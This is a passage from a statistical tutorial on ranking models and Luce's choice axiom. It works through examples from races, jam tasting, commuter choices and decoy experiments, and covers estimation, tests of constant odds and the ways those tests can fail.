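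The algorithm converged in 26 iterations, using about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method, the standard alternative, did not work reliably on its own. A hybrid of the two methods needed only 10 iterations but 14.45 million operations, largely because Newton's method inverts an 82-by-82 matrix at each iteration.

| Driver | Average place | Races | Log-worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
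| P. Jones | 4.00 | 1 | 4.15 | 1.57 |
| S. Pruett | 6.00 | 1 | 3.62 | 1.53 |
| M. Bliss | 14.00 | 1 | 2.23 | 1.47 |
| M. Martin | 12.17 | 36 | 2.08 | 1.05 |
| R. Wallace | 13.17 | 36 | 2.06 | 1.05 |
| T. Stewart | 12.61 | 36 | 1.83 | 1.05 |

Jones has the highest estimated worth, based on a single fourth-place finish. Taken literally, the log-worths mean that Jones would finish ahead of Martin 89 per cent of the time.

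Each log-worth is a difference from that of A. Cameron, who finished 42nd in a single race, so the uncertainty in Cameron's log-worth contributes to every standard error in the last column. It accounts for most of the 1.05 shown for drivers with 36 races. The gap between Jones and Martin is 2.07, with a standard error of about 1.2 by a rough calculation that treats the drivers' errors as independent. The gap is less than two standard errors, so the data don't establish that Jones was the better driver.

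Wallace has a higher estimate than Stewart despite a worse average place. Hunter takes such reversals as a sign that the model accounts for the strength of the opposition, but these two drivers entered the same 36 races. The more likely reason is that the model penalises very bad finishes more than an average does. A driver who finishes 1st and 42nd in two fields of 43 has the same average place, 21.5, as one who finishes 21st and 22nd, but a single update from equal worths gives the steadier driver about 2.5 times the worth of the other.

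Hunter also warns against treating the standard errors as the true spread of the estimates over repeated seasons, because any driver could by chance win or lose every contest, and that driver's estimate would then be infinite.

### Breaking rankings into pairs

Many programs accept only paired comparisons, so analysts often break rankings into pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model. Whether this recovers the worths depends on which pairs they keep.

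The ranking A, B, C, D consists of three choices. A beat B, C and D, then B beat C and D, and then C beat D. Under Luce's axiom, recording the chosen item as beating every other available item gives the right odds for every pair. Full breaking, which keeps all six comparisons, therefore works. So does keeping all the comparisons from only the first choice or, as the previous section showed, only the last. With a top-2 ranking, the analyst keeps the first two choices and records no comparisons between the unlisted jams.

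Keeping only neighbouring pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D) does not work, because it discards part of each choice in a way that depends on the result. With the usual worths, A stands directly above D in 27.7 per cent of complete rankings and D directly above A in 11.9 per cent. The odds of A over D in these pairs are therefore 2.3 instead of 4, and more data won't correct them. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses neighbouring pairs as an example of dependent comparisons, because the ranking itself determines which items are compared.

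Analysts can also choose the pairs by name before looking at the ranking. Hajek and colleagues randomly split the items in each ranking into pairs that share no item, such as A with C and B with D. The results of these comparisons are independent, as the exponential clocks of the first section imply, but a ranking of four jams yields two comparisons instead of six.

Full breaking keeps more of the information, but its comparisons are not independent. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that the worths which best fit the broken data, on average over possible rankings, are still the true ones. The damage is to the precision and, above all, to the standard errors. For items of equal worth in a large, well-connected study, their variance formulas give the following:

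| Items in each ranking | Extra variance from full breaking | True standard error divided by the one that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 9% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 15% | 1.91 |
| 43 | 26% | 3.83 |

The loss of precision is modest, but with rankings of ten items, an ordinary Bradley-Terry program would report standard errors about half the correct size. Analysts can avoid this with a corrected formula or by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

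Han and Xu recommend full breaking for long rankings because it makes standard errors easier to compute. In simulations with 1,000 items and rankings of three to six items, full breaking gave an average standard error of 0.112, compared with 0.105 for the full likelihood, but computing the standard errors took 5.5 seconds instead of 284. For the same reason, they used full breaking on 6,328 Hong Kong horse races, most of them with 12 or 14 runners.

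The full likelihood is more practical than it appears from this comparison. It takes so much computation in their simulations because they average over all possible orders of each race. Hunter's standard errors for races of 43 cars avoid this average by using the curvature of the log-likelihood for the observed order.

### Spectral methods

Spectral methods estimate worths from a random walk. The walk moves from each item to items that beat it, so it spends more time on stronger items. If A has four times the worth of D, the walk should move from D to A with four times the probability of the reverse move. Moves in the two directions then balance when the walk is on A four times as often as on D. The long-run shares of time therefore estimate the worths, and a computer can find them quickly as an eigenvector of the matrix of move probabilities.

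The weight given to each choice affects the precision of the estimates. In the two-judge example, equal weights give A, B and C shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Dividing each choice's weight by the number of items on offer gives 40, 36 and 24 per cent, much closer to the maximum likelihood shares of 38, 38 and 24. Fan and colleagues recommend two rounds. The first estimates the total worth of each choice set, and the second divides each choice's weight by that total. They prove that in large samples the two-round estimates are as precise as maximum likelihood. Like maximum likelihood, the method requires strong connectivity to give every item a positive share.

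### How many rankings are enough?

Hajek and colleagues measure the amount of data by adding up the number of items in every judge's ranking, so 100 rankings of five items count as 500. To estimate the worths of n items reliably, this total must grow at least in proportion to n. If the organisers assign items to judges at random, a total proportional to n × ln n is enough.

The logarithm is needed because random assignment can leave some items out. If 1,000 items appear five times each on average, about seven will not appear at all. Going from a thousand items to a million doubles the logarithm, so each item needs to appear only about twice as often. These results describe how the requirement grows, but they don't give the sample size for a particular study, which depends on the spread of the worths and the precision required.

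Longer rankings give more information per tasting. Hajek and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error variance. For equal worths and a fixed total number of tastings, this bound is proportional to 4 for pairs, 2.57 for rankings of three and 1.41 for rankings of ten. Ten-item rankings could therefore match the precision of pairs with about 35 per cent of the tastings, if judges ranked ten jams as reliably as two. Judges may be less reliable with ten, since the palates of Bradley's tasters tired.

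Recording only the winner of each group gives less precise estimates than recording the full ranking. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for groups of a fixed size, the error shrinks at the same rate with either kind of data. But in Han and Xu's simulations with 1,000 items, the standard error was 0.187 with winners only and 0.105 with full rankings, so a study that recorded only winners would need about three times as many groups to reach the same precision.

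The precision of the estimates also depends on which items are compared. Suppose thousands of judges compare jams from the same region, but only four comparisons link one region to the other. The standard error of the log-worth gap between the two regions is then at least 1, even if those four comparisons are between evenly matched jams. A 95 per cent interval for the ratio of worths runs at least from about a seventh of the estimate to seven times the estimate, and further tastings within each region cannot make it narrower than that. Hajek and colleagues' error bounds reflect such weak links between groups, and they recommend random assignment because it tends to avoid them.

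Much of the early theory assumed that comparisons were assigned at random, but real networks are often uneven. Han and Xu prove that the estimates still converge to the true worths in many uneven networks, including clustered ones. Reliable confidence intervals require a more balanced network. In one of their simulations, 30 of 300 items formed a separate group, and adding comparisons only within that group made its 95 per cent intervals cover the true values much less often. The extra data narrowed the intervals, but the estimates also depended on the other 270 items, whose worths remained less certain. Fang and colleagues still list a general theory for uneven networks as an open problem.

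The spectral study by Fan and colleagues covers fixed networks in which each group of items may meet only once, provided the network is dense enough and no item has far less information than the rest. It also gives confidence intervals for ranks, which readers of a league table often want. The method computes simultaneous intervals for all the differences in log-worth, then counts how many items are clearly above or below each one. With four items, if A is clearly above D and no other difference is clear, A could rank first to third, D could rank second to fourth, and B and C could each rank anywhere.

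## Where is Luce's axiom plausible, and how can it be tested?

If the odds of choosing A over B depend on whether C is also available, Luce's axiom fails, and the estimated worths are a compromise that varies with the choice sets used. Collecting more rankings makes the estimates more precise but does not remove this dependence. An analyst therefore needs some reason to expect constant odds, and preferably a test of that assumption.

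### Conditions for constant odds

Under the axiom, a new item takes choices from the existing ones in proportion to their worths. Adding D to A, B and C, for instance, lowers the probability of each by a tenth of its previous value. This is reasonable only if D is an equally close substitute for all three. The economist Daniel McFadden, who brought the model into the study of travel and other everyday choices, advised in 1974 using it only where people plausibly see the options as distinct and weigh them independently.

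McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the example of people who split evenly between a pony and a bicycle. If the seller adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour, people who wanted the pony will still want it, so the pony should keep half the choices and each bicycle should get a quarter. The constant odds required by Luce's axiom would instead give each option a third. The model is therefore more plausible for a fair with one raspberry, one plum, one fig and one apricot jam than for a fair with three raspberry jams and a plum.

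Judges should also share the same worths, because pooled data can violate the axiom even when every judge obeys it. Suppose half of the judges have worths of 8, 1 and 8 for A, B and C, and the other half have worths of 1, 8 and 1. Offered only A and B, they split evenly overall. Adding C lowers the pooled odds of A over B to about 2 to 3, because C takes most of its choices from judges who would have picked A.

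Fitting separate worths for each judge removes this problem if each judge's tastes are stable, but they may not be. McFadden points out that one person who draws fresh tastes at every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different fixed tastes who each choose once. The choices of a judge who prefers sweet jam on some days and sharp jam on others are therefore also a mixture.

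In terms of noisy scores, the random influences on different items should be independent. A good mood that raises every score equally doesn't matter, but an influence that only some items share will change the odds. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a set of teaching notes, uses the example of American polls in 2008 that offered John McCain, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Voters who liked Clinton more than their age or education would predict probably liked Obama more too. When Clinton left the race, most of her supporters could be expected to move to Obama, so the three-way poll understated his odds against McCain.

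The axiom also requires an item's worth to stay the same whatever it is compared with. A fairly sweet jam may taste sharp after a very sweet one, and its worth then depends on the other jams. Organisers can reduce this effect with water and a random tasting order, but they can do less about a judge who compares every other jam with the most expensive one.

In *The choice axiom after twenty years* (1977), as quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Luce called the axiom's role as a canon of rationality "perhaps the greatest strength" it had. But people may not meet that standard, and it applies to one chooser at a time. The teaching notes retell a story in which the comedian Groucho Marx ordered steak from a menu of steak, fish and chicken, then switched to chicken when he heard the fish had run out. One diner who does this seems irrational. According to the notes, however, data from many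 people can violate constant odds even if everyone is rational. McFadden's pony and bicycle buyers are an example.

### Evidence from experiments

Perception researchers know a version of the axiom as the constant-ratio rule. Suppose a listener hears the syllable "pa" through noise and answers "pa" 60 per cent of the time, "ta" 20 per cent and "ka" 20 per cent. If the experimenter removes "ka" from the list, the rule predicts 75 per cent for "pa" and 25 per cent for "ta". Frank Clarke, who proposed the rule in 1957, found that it predicted listeners' confusions among spoken syllables fairly well. These conditions favour the axiom because the same listener can repeat the task many times with little reason to change tastes.

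Not all perception experiments favour Luce's model. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) had two undergraduates judge eight levels of loudness using eight response categories, with neutral payoffs and with payoffs that favoured some answers. Luce's model and the study's version of Thurstone's model make different predictions when there are three or more categories. The answers did not depart significantly from the predictions of Thurstone's model, so they give no reason to prefer Luce's. Two subjects are very few, but the result is not surprising. Loudness levels lie on a scale, and a listener who mishears a tone is likely to choose a neighbouring level, so the responses are not distinct in McFadden's sense.

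Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, asked people to compare occupations in pairs or to rank them. They tested the axiom separately from Luce's Ranking Postulate, which assumes that people build a ranking by repeated choice. The data gave "qualified support" to the axiom but did not support the postulate. Skvoretz and colleagues concluded that Luce's theory could measure prestige, provided researchers who used rankings structured the task appropriately. The gap between choices and rankings that Yellott found in theory can thus appear in real data.

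### A worked test

Suppose the organisers offer only A and B to 210 judges, and all four jams to another 300 judges from the same population. The expected numbers in the table come from fitting one set of worths to both groups.

| Jam chosen | Only A and B offered: observed | Expected | All four offered: observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
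| C | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| D | – | – | 30 | 30 |

The odds of A over B are 4 to 3 when those two are alone and 10 to 11 when C and D are present. An analyst can check in three ways whether chance could explain the difference.

The most direct way is to compare the two odds:

1. Take logarithms, which gives 0.288 for the pair and −0.095 for the full set. The difference is 0.383.
2. Add the reciprocals of the four counts for A and B and take the square root. This gives the standard error, 0.196.
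3. Divide the difference by its standard error. The result is 1.95, just short of the 1.96 needed to reject constant odds at the 5 per cent level.

Another way to test the axiom is to compare observed with fitted counts. The two groups together chose A 220 times and B 200 times, so the fitted odds of A over B are 11 to 10. C and D each appear in only one choice set, so their worths can adjust to match their counts exactly. The analyst squares the difference between the observed and fitted counts in each cell, divides by the fitted count, and sums over the cells to get 3.82.

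The threshold for this total depends on the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of free probabilities in the data minus the number of free worths. The pair has one free probability and the full set has three, making four in total. The four items have three free worths, so there is one degree of freedom. The 5 per cent threshold is then 3.84, so this test also narrowly fails to reject the axiom. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) uses the same statistic and notes that it approximates a likelihood-ratio test.

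A likelihood-ratio test compares the worth model with a richer model that gives each choice set its own probabilities and includes the worth model as a special case. Twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods is also 3.82, and the threshold is the same because the richer model has one more free parameter.

None of the tests rejects the axiom at the 5 per cent level, although A went from favourite to second place. If the true change in the odds were as large as the observed one, tests of this size would detect it only about half the time. A confidence interval is more informative than the test results. Adding C and D multiplies the odds of A over B by a factor with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a fall of more than half.

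McFadden warns that the comparison of frequencies behaves poorly when the data contain only one choice from each set. This is common in studies with many items. A hundred jams make 161,700 possible groups of three, so few groups would come up twice in a random design. A likelihood-ratio test against a smaller alternative model is then more practical. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* provides such a model, which extends the worth model to include a limited class of context effects. The two models fit equally well when the odds are constant.

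The design must also make violations detectable. Suppose there are three choice sets: {A, B}, {C, D} and {C, D, E}. Only the odds of choosing C over D can contradict the axiom, because C and D are the only pair that appears in two sets. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm use a similar design to show that if nobody chooses C from the larger set, a model that allows some available items to have zero probability of being chosen will fit any remaining frequencies.

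### Tests that use one choice set

Surveys often offer everyone the same options, so analysts can't compare real choices from different sets. The economists Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a substitute in 1984, and Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao proposed another in 1985. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, explains the method with an American election between Bill Clinton, George Bush and Ross Perot. The model includes voters' characteristics, such as age, each with a coefficient for its effect on the odds of Clinton over Bush. The Hausman-McFadden test then works as follows:

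1. Fit the model to all the voters.
2. Delete everyone who chose Perot, and fit it again to the rest.
3. Compare the two sets of coefficients. Under constant odds, both estimate the same quantities, so they should differ only by chance. A large difference, relative to its standard error, is evidence against the axiom.

Everyone in these data voted on a ballot that included Perot, and the second step only removes his voters from the sample. If the model had no voter characteristics, the test could not detect a violation of the axiom, because deleting Perot's voters leaves the Clinton and Bush counts, and therefore their estimated odds, unchanged. An analyst with a basic Plackett-Luce model and no information about the judges therefore needs data from different choice sets to test the axiom.

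The Hausman-McFadden test also has statistical problems. Its statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution, which has no negative values, yet *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* reports that negative results are common. They arise because the formula uses the difference between two estimated variances, and in a finite sample the estimate that should be larger may be smaller. The Small-Hsiao test avoids this by splitting the sample at random, but its result can depend on the split. The teaching notes, whose author helped write a widely available program for these tests, conclude that the tests work poorly in the situations social scientists usually face.

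Two-round elections come closer to an experiment. Voters choose from all the candidates in the first round and from only two in the runoff (*Survey Statistics*, Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026), so an analyst can compare the odds between the two finalists in each round. But campaigning continues between rounds and different people may turn out, so a change in the odds does not necessarily violate Luce's axiom. A survey can avoid both problems by asking the same people about both ballots on the same day.

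Some software reports probabilities directly, so they don't have to be estimated from choices. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) sets out a preregistered test for one such commercial model, jev-1.13.0, which receives a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Users who compare these probabilities across calls implicitly assume that they don't depend on which other options were listed. Precision is limited because the model reports probabilities in steps of 0.01. If it gives 0.04 to one option and 0.01 to another, the odds before rounding to the nearest step could be anywhere from 2.3 to 9.

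### How much data a test needs

Luce recognised in 1959 that the axiom would be hard to test. *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) reports that he calculated that a reliable test would need several thousand observations, and suggested perception experiments to obtain them. The worked example gives similar figures. With the judges divided between the two choice sets in the same proportions, detecting a 20 per cent change in the odds four times out of five would take nearly 5,000 judges, and detecting a 10 per cent change would take about 17,000.

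Rare choices make the problem worse. If one judge in a hundred picks a jam, a sample of 300 will contain about three such choices, and the 95 per cent interval for the jam's odds against a popular one will run from about a third of the estimate to three times it. Ahn and colleagues note that estimates of such ratios can have arbitrarily large variance.

They propose testing averages instead, when the items have measurable attributes. Suppose the organisers know the sugar, acidity and price of each jam. Under the axiom, the average attributes of the jams chosen from all four must be a weighted average of the average when judges choose only between A and B and the average when they choose only between C and D. Averages are easier to estimate than ratios, so this test should need fewer judges, though it can miss violations that preserve this relationship.

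A test that could detect any violation of the axiom would need far more data. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that the number of choices a test needs to have a low error rate against even the hardest-to-detect violations grows exponentially with the number of items. This is because the number of ways to violate the axiom grows so fast. Four items have 17 free choice probabilities, ten have 4,097, and twenty have more than nine million. A violation can consist of small deviations spread over many choice sets, with none large enough to detect on its own.

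This limit applies to every possible test, so an analyst can avoid it only by asking a narrower question. Seshadri and Ugander find that the minimum grows only in proportion to the number of items if the test covers just pairs. But as an earlier section showed, an analyst cannot tell from pairs whether adding a third item changes the odds, which is often the question of interest. It is usually better to pick a few suspect items, such as two similar jams, and offer them to many judges with and without each other.

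### Violations in recent data

Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, tested the axiom on various data sets and reported how often it failed. They treated violations as a reason to group close competitors together, which fits McFadden's advice about similar options.

A study of consumer demand, *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026), rejects the axiom using a test by Amit Gandhi and Jean-François Houde that requires data on market shares but no experiment. If the axiom holds, the ratio of a product's market share to the share of people who buy nothing should depend only on that product's own price and features. Adding measures of how closely rival products resemble it should therefore make no difference, but in this study they made a large difference (F = 68.5, p < 0.0001).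 This result could also arise if the model omits a feature that is common in crowded parts of the market, because the measures of resemblance may pick up that feature's effect.

Experimenters who look for violations of Luce's axiom often choose items that are likely to produce them, so a list of published failures could make the axiom seem less plausible than it is. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* compares choice sets designed to produce violations with sets drawn at random from the same items. In both data sets, people chose which of several items was most similar to a target item. Both showed significant violations of similar size.

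The researchers measured the size of the violations with posterior predictive checks. They fitted the constant-odds model, simulated new data from it many times, and compared the real departures from the model with the simulated ones. This distinguishes a large violation from a trivial one that is statistically significant only because the sample is huge. In a separate check, they found no sign that the participants belonged to groups with different views of similarity, so they attributed the violations to interactions among the items on offer.

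## What goes wrong when items are similar, context matters or judges differ?

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom gives absurd predictions when two items are nearly the same. In the usual version of his objection, commuters choose a car and a blue bus equally often. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in color. People who prefer to drive have no reason to switch, so the car should keep its share and the blue bus should lose half of its share to the red bus (Blavatskyy, 2023).

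| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Luce's axiom | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Plausible result | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The axiom gives equal shares because every pair has even odds, as with McFadden's pony and two bicycles. With nine buses in different colours, the car's predicted share would fall to a tenth.

Adding duplicates can also change which option is chosen most often. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, imagine a traveller who, choosing between a train and any one of three similar buses, takes the bus 60 per cent of the time. Offered all four, the traveller takes each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. The train is then the most probable choice, even though it is less probable than each bus in a pair. No worths can produce this, because the item with the highest worth is the most probable choice in every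 set that contains it.

A new item takes more than its proportional share of choices from the items it resembles, a pattern psychologists call the similarity effect. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky tested for it by having eight people choose repeatedly among gambles, college applicants described by two scores, and squares filled with dots. Each set of three contained two similar options and one that differed from both. With the gambles and the applicants, people chose the dissimilar option more often than constant odds would allow. When they had to find the square with the most dots, constant odds fit their choices reasonably well.

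### Merging the duplicates

A defender of the axiom can reply that the commuters are choosing between a car and a bus, so the analyst should merge the two buses into one item before fitting the model. The merged bus then has the same worth as the car, and the model correctly predicts that half the commuters will drive.

This works if the duplicates are exact and the analyst can recognise them. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other never changes the probability of choosing anything else. Physical likeness isn't enough, since a commuter who cares about colour would not treat a red bus and a blue bus as the same option.

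Options can overlap even when no two are duplicates that could be merged. In another example from Gul and colleagues, a traveller is equally likely to want either of two destinations and doesn't care about the airline. Airline R flies to both, S only to the first and T only to the second, so R duplicates S and T together but neither alone. When R and S are on offer, R gets everyone who wants the second destination and half of those who want the first, or 3/4 in total. R also gets 3/4 against T. Under the axiom, these odds of 3 to 1 give R, S and T worths of 3, 1 and 1, so R should get 3/5 of the choices when all three are on offer. It actually gets 1/2, because it splits each destination's passengers equally with one rival.

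Similarity is also usually a matter of degree. Suppose the scores of the car and the two buses have the same average and normally distributed noise, and the noise for the two buses is correlated. If the correlation is 0, the buses are as different from each other as from the car, and if it is 1, they always have the same score and the choice between them is random.

| Correlation between the buses' scores | Car chosen from all three | Car ranked between the buses |
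|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 23.0% |
| 0.9 | 44.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, keeping the buses separate predicts 33.3 per cent for the car and merging them predicts 50 per cent, so both are wrong. Merging also fails for rankings such as "red bus, car, blue bus", which can't be expressed with one car and one bus. The frequency of such rankings is useful because if a third item almost never comes between two others, the two are close substitutes, at least for these judges.

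### One population, three estimates

Suppose the commuters rank all three options. Half put the car first and half put it last, and the two buses are in random order, so each of the four resulting orders has probability 1/4. By symmetry the two buses have the same estimated worth, so set it to 1 and call the car's worth x. Even with unlimited data, the estimate of x depends on the kind of data the analyst collects.

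**Pairs.** The car beats a given bus half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula requires x/(x + 1) = 1/2, so x = 1.

**First choices.** The car comes first half the time, so x/(x + 2) = 1/2 and x = 2.

**Complete rankings.** The likelihood is highest when the number of times judges pick the car equals the number the model expects. Judges pick the car in half of the first choices and in none of the second choices. The car is on offer in every first choice, where the model gives it a probability of x/(x + 2). It is still on offer in half of the second choices, where its probability is x/(x + 1). Therefore

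1/2 = x/(x + 2) + 1/2 × x/(x + 1).

This simplifies to 2x² + x − 2 = 0, and the positive solution is x = (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78.

| Data | Worth of the car | Predicted: car first of three | Predicted: car beats a bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | 0.78 | 28% | 44% |
| Pairs | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| First choices | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Truth | – | 50% | 50% |

The complete rankings contain the most information but give the worst prediction of first choices. The fitted model predicts that 28 per cent of commuters will put the car first, when 50 per cent do. Commuters who put the car first choose it once, and their later choice between the buses does not affect its estimated worth, while those who put it last pass over it twice. The fitted worth is a compromise between the first choice, in which the car is chosen half the time, and the second, in which it always loses if it is still available.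 The model also predicts that the car will come between the buses 32 per cent of the time, which never happens.

If Luce's axiom held and the judges ranked by repeated choice, all three kinds of data would lead to the same worths as the sample grew. Here even the order differs. The car's estimated worth is below that of each bus with complete rankings, equal to it with pairs, and above it with first choices. The method of fitting also matters. An analyst who breaks the complete rankings into all their pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model gets a car-to-bus worth ratio of 1, while the full likelihood gives 0.78 from the same rankings. An analyst who pools equal numbers of first choices and car-against-bus comparisons gets √2 (about 1.41), which fits neither kind of data.

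More duplicates widen the gap. With ten buses instead of two, and half the population still ranking the car first and the other half ranking it last, the car's estimated worth is 10 from first choices and 0.39 from complete rankings. The second estimate implies that the car comes first less than 4 per cent of the time.

When Luce's choice axiom fails, a worth is meaningful only for the kind of incomplete ranking used to estimate it. Two studies of the same people can therefore produce different worths if they use different kinds of ranking, even without errors in sampling or arithmetic.

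### Judges who differ

Every commuter in the bus example could satisfy the axiom. Suppose half are drivers, with worths of 9 for the car and 1 for each bus, and half are bus riders, with worths of 1 for the car and 9 for each bus.

| | Car, when offered with the blue bus only | Car, from all three | Blue bus, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 90% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| Bus riders | 10% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
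| Everyone | 50% | 43.5% | 28.2% |

The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus are 9 to 1 among drivers and 1 to 9 among bus riders, with or without the red bus. For the two groups combined, adding the red bus raises the odds from even to 1.54 to 1, because most people who choose the red bus are bus riders.

The jam judges with opposite tastes in the previous section violated the axiom for the same reason. If each person chooses only once, a mixed population like this can give the same data as one in which every commuter is undecided and sees the buses as near-duplicates. Asking each person twice can distinguish the two populations. If each answer is a fresh draw from that person's own probabilities, commuters in the mixed population will give the same answer to the car-or-blue-bus question both times in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if everyone has even odds.

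People do not change their minds when the red bus appears, even though the three estimates conflict. The car ranks above the blue bus half the time whether or not the red bus is in the ranking, and a single distribution over complete orders accounts for the pairs, the first choices and the full rankings. The worth model fails because no set of worths can reproduce that distribution. A mixture model with separate worths for drivers and bus riders could come close.

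### Regularity and the attraction effect

Some violations are more serious because no fixed distribution over orders can account for them. They break regularity, the condition that adding an item to a choice set never raises another item's chance of being chosen.

The worth model satisfies regularity because a new item only adds to the denominator. If each judge in a population satisfies regularity, their average choice probabilities do too. Every random utility model also satisfies regularity. If the car has the highest score among the car, the blue bus and the red bus, it also has a higher score than the blue bus, so it would still have been chosen without the red bus. This holds for any noise distribution, even if scores are correlated or judges differ, as long as the scores stay the same when the choice set changes.

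Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted. An experiment with gambles in 1963 had found constant odds failing while regularity held. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, then broke it with an option that almost nobody wanted. One of their examples uses six-packs of beer, with quality rated out of 100:

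| | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs as much as the target and is worse, so the target dominates it. The competitor does not dominate the decoy, because the decoy has one advantage over it, a lower price. Huber and colleagues call such an option asymmetrically dominated.

Worths can give wrong predictions about the decoy even when people choose between only two items. Suppose people choose the target and the competitor equally often, and choose the target over the decoy 99 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that people will also choose the competitor over the decoy 99 times in 100. But a buyer who cares mainly about price may well choose the decoy over the competitor.

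Huber and colleagues gave 153 business students choices of this kind among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. The target's share was on average 9.2 percentage points higher among students who saw a decoy than among those who did not, with gains ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions. A decoy raised one car's share from 44 to 66 per cent. Regularity failed in 18 of the 24 comparisons.

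The direction of the change matters because students chose the decoy only about 2 per cent of the time. If nobody chooses the decoy, any shift between the other two options raises the share of one of them and technically breaks regularity. Random variation would have favoured the target in about half of the 24 comparisons.

In a second, weaker test two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share fell from 56 per cent with the decoys to 53 per cent without them, and 63 per cent of the reversals between target and competitor went the way the theory predicted. Huber and colleagues suggest that students remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

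They were less sure why it happens. A decoy of very low quality might make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. If so, a decoy with a quality of 30 should help the target more than one with a quality of 40, but the gain was about 13 points for both. Or people may compare options two at a time and count wins, and the decoy gives the target an easy win. In either case, the target's value depends on the other options, which a fixed worth cannot represent.

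### Does the effect survive outside the laboratory?

Most early demonstrations described every option by two numbers, but people seldom choose between options described that way. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or chose between familiar products. None of the studies, which had between 68 and 681 participants each, showed an attraction effect. The researchers then kept the options the same but showed the chance of winning a gamble either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel.

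| Target | How people learned about it | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Cherry drink (decoy: diluted cherry) | Tasting | 47% | 48% |
| Grape drink (decoy: diluted grape) | Tasting | 53% | 39% |

The drinks experiment is the closest in this literature to judges tasting jam. The fall in grape's popularity was not quite significant (p = 0.06), but it points towards what Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect, in which adding a similar but worse option makes the original less popular.

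A repulsion effect can break regularity too. In a study of bottled water, adding an unappealing decoy cut the target's share from 70 to 52 per cent. Only 2 per cent of people chose the decoy, so the competitor's share must have risen from 30 to 46 per cent. This was the only one of the 19 results that was significant at the 1 per cent level. If none of the effects existed, 19 studies would still produce at least one such result about one time in six.

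*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product, 11 of which gave a reliable effect. If "reliable" means significant at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would give about five.

But numerical descriptions do not fully explain the attraction effect. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that found it in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, which cannot read numbers. It also cites an experiment that described tasks to people by numerical difficulty and length and found a weak repulsion effect. In their own experiment, which they designed before collecting the data, the researchers asked people to choose between apartments and found a robust attraction effect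 with both numbers and graphs. The strength of the effect varied with the format and with the order in which the three apartments appeared, but not with whether the layout made it easy to compare them attribute by attribute.

The largest data set covers 3.6 million wine purchases in British grocery stores. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* and found that shoppers were more likely to choose a wine when a dominated alternative was available. This is good evidence that the effect can occur among large and varied ranges of real products, but it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, because nobody assigned the decoys at random and stores may stock inferior alternatives to wines that already sell well.

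These studies suggest that decoy effects occur mainly when people compare descriptions side by side, as on a shopping website or in a survey with a table of attributes. For items that people taste, hear or already know, similarity between items and differences between judges seem more likely than decoys to cause problems.

### The compromise effect

An option can also gain by being in the middle. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported that people split evenly between two cameras priced at about $170 and $240. Another group could also choose a third camera at about $470.

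| Camera | Two offered (106 people) | Three offered (115 people) |
|---|---|---|
| $170 | 50% | 22% |
| $240 | 50% | 57% |
| $470 | – | 21% |

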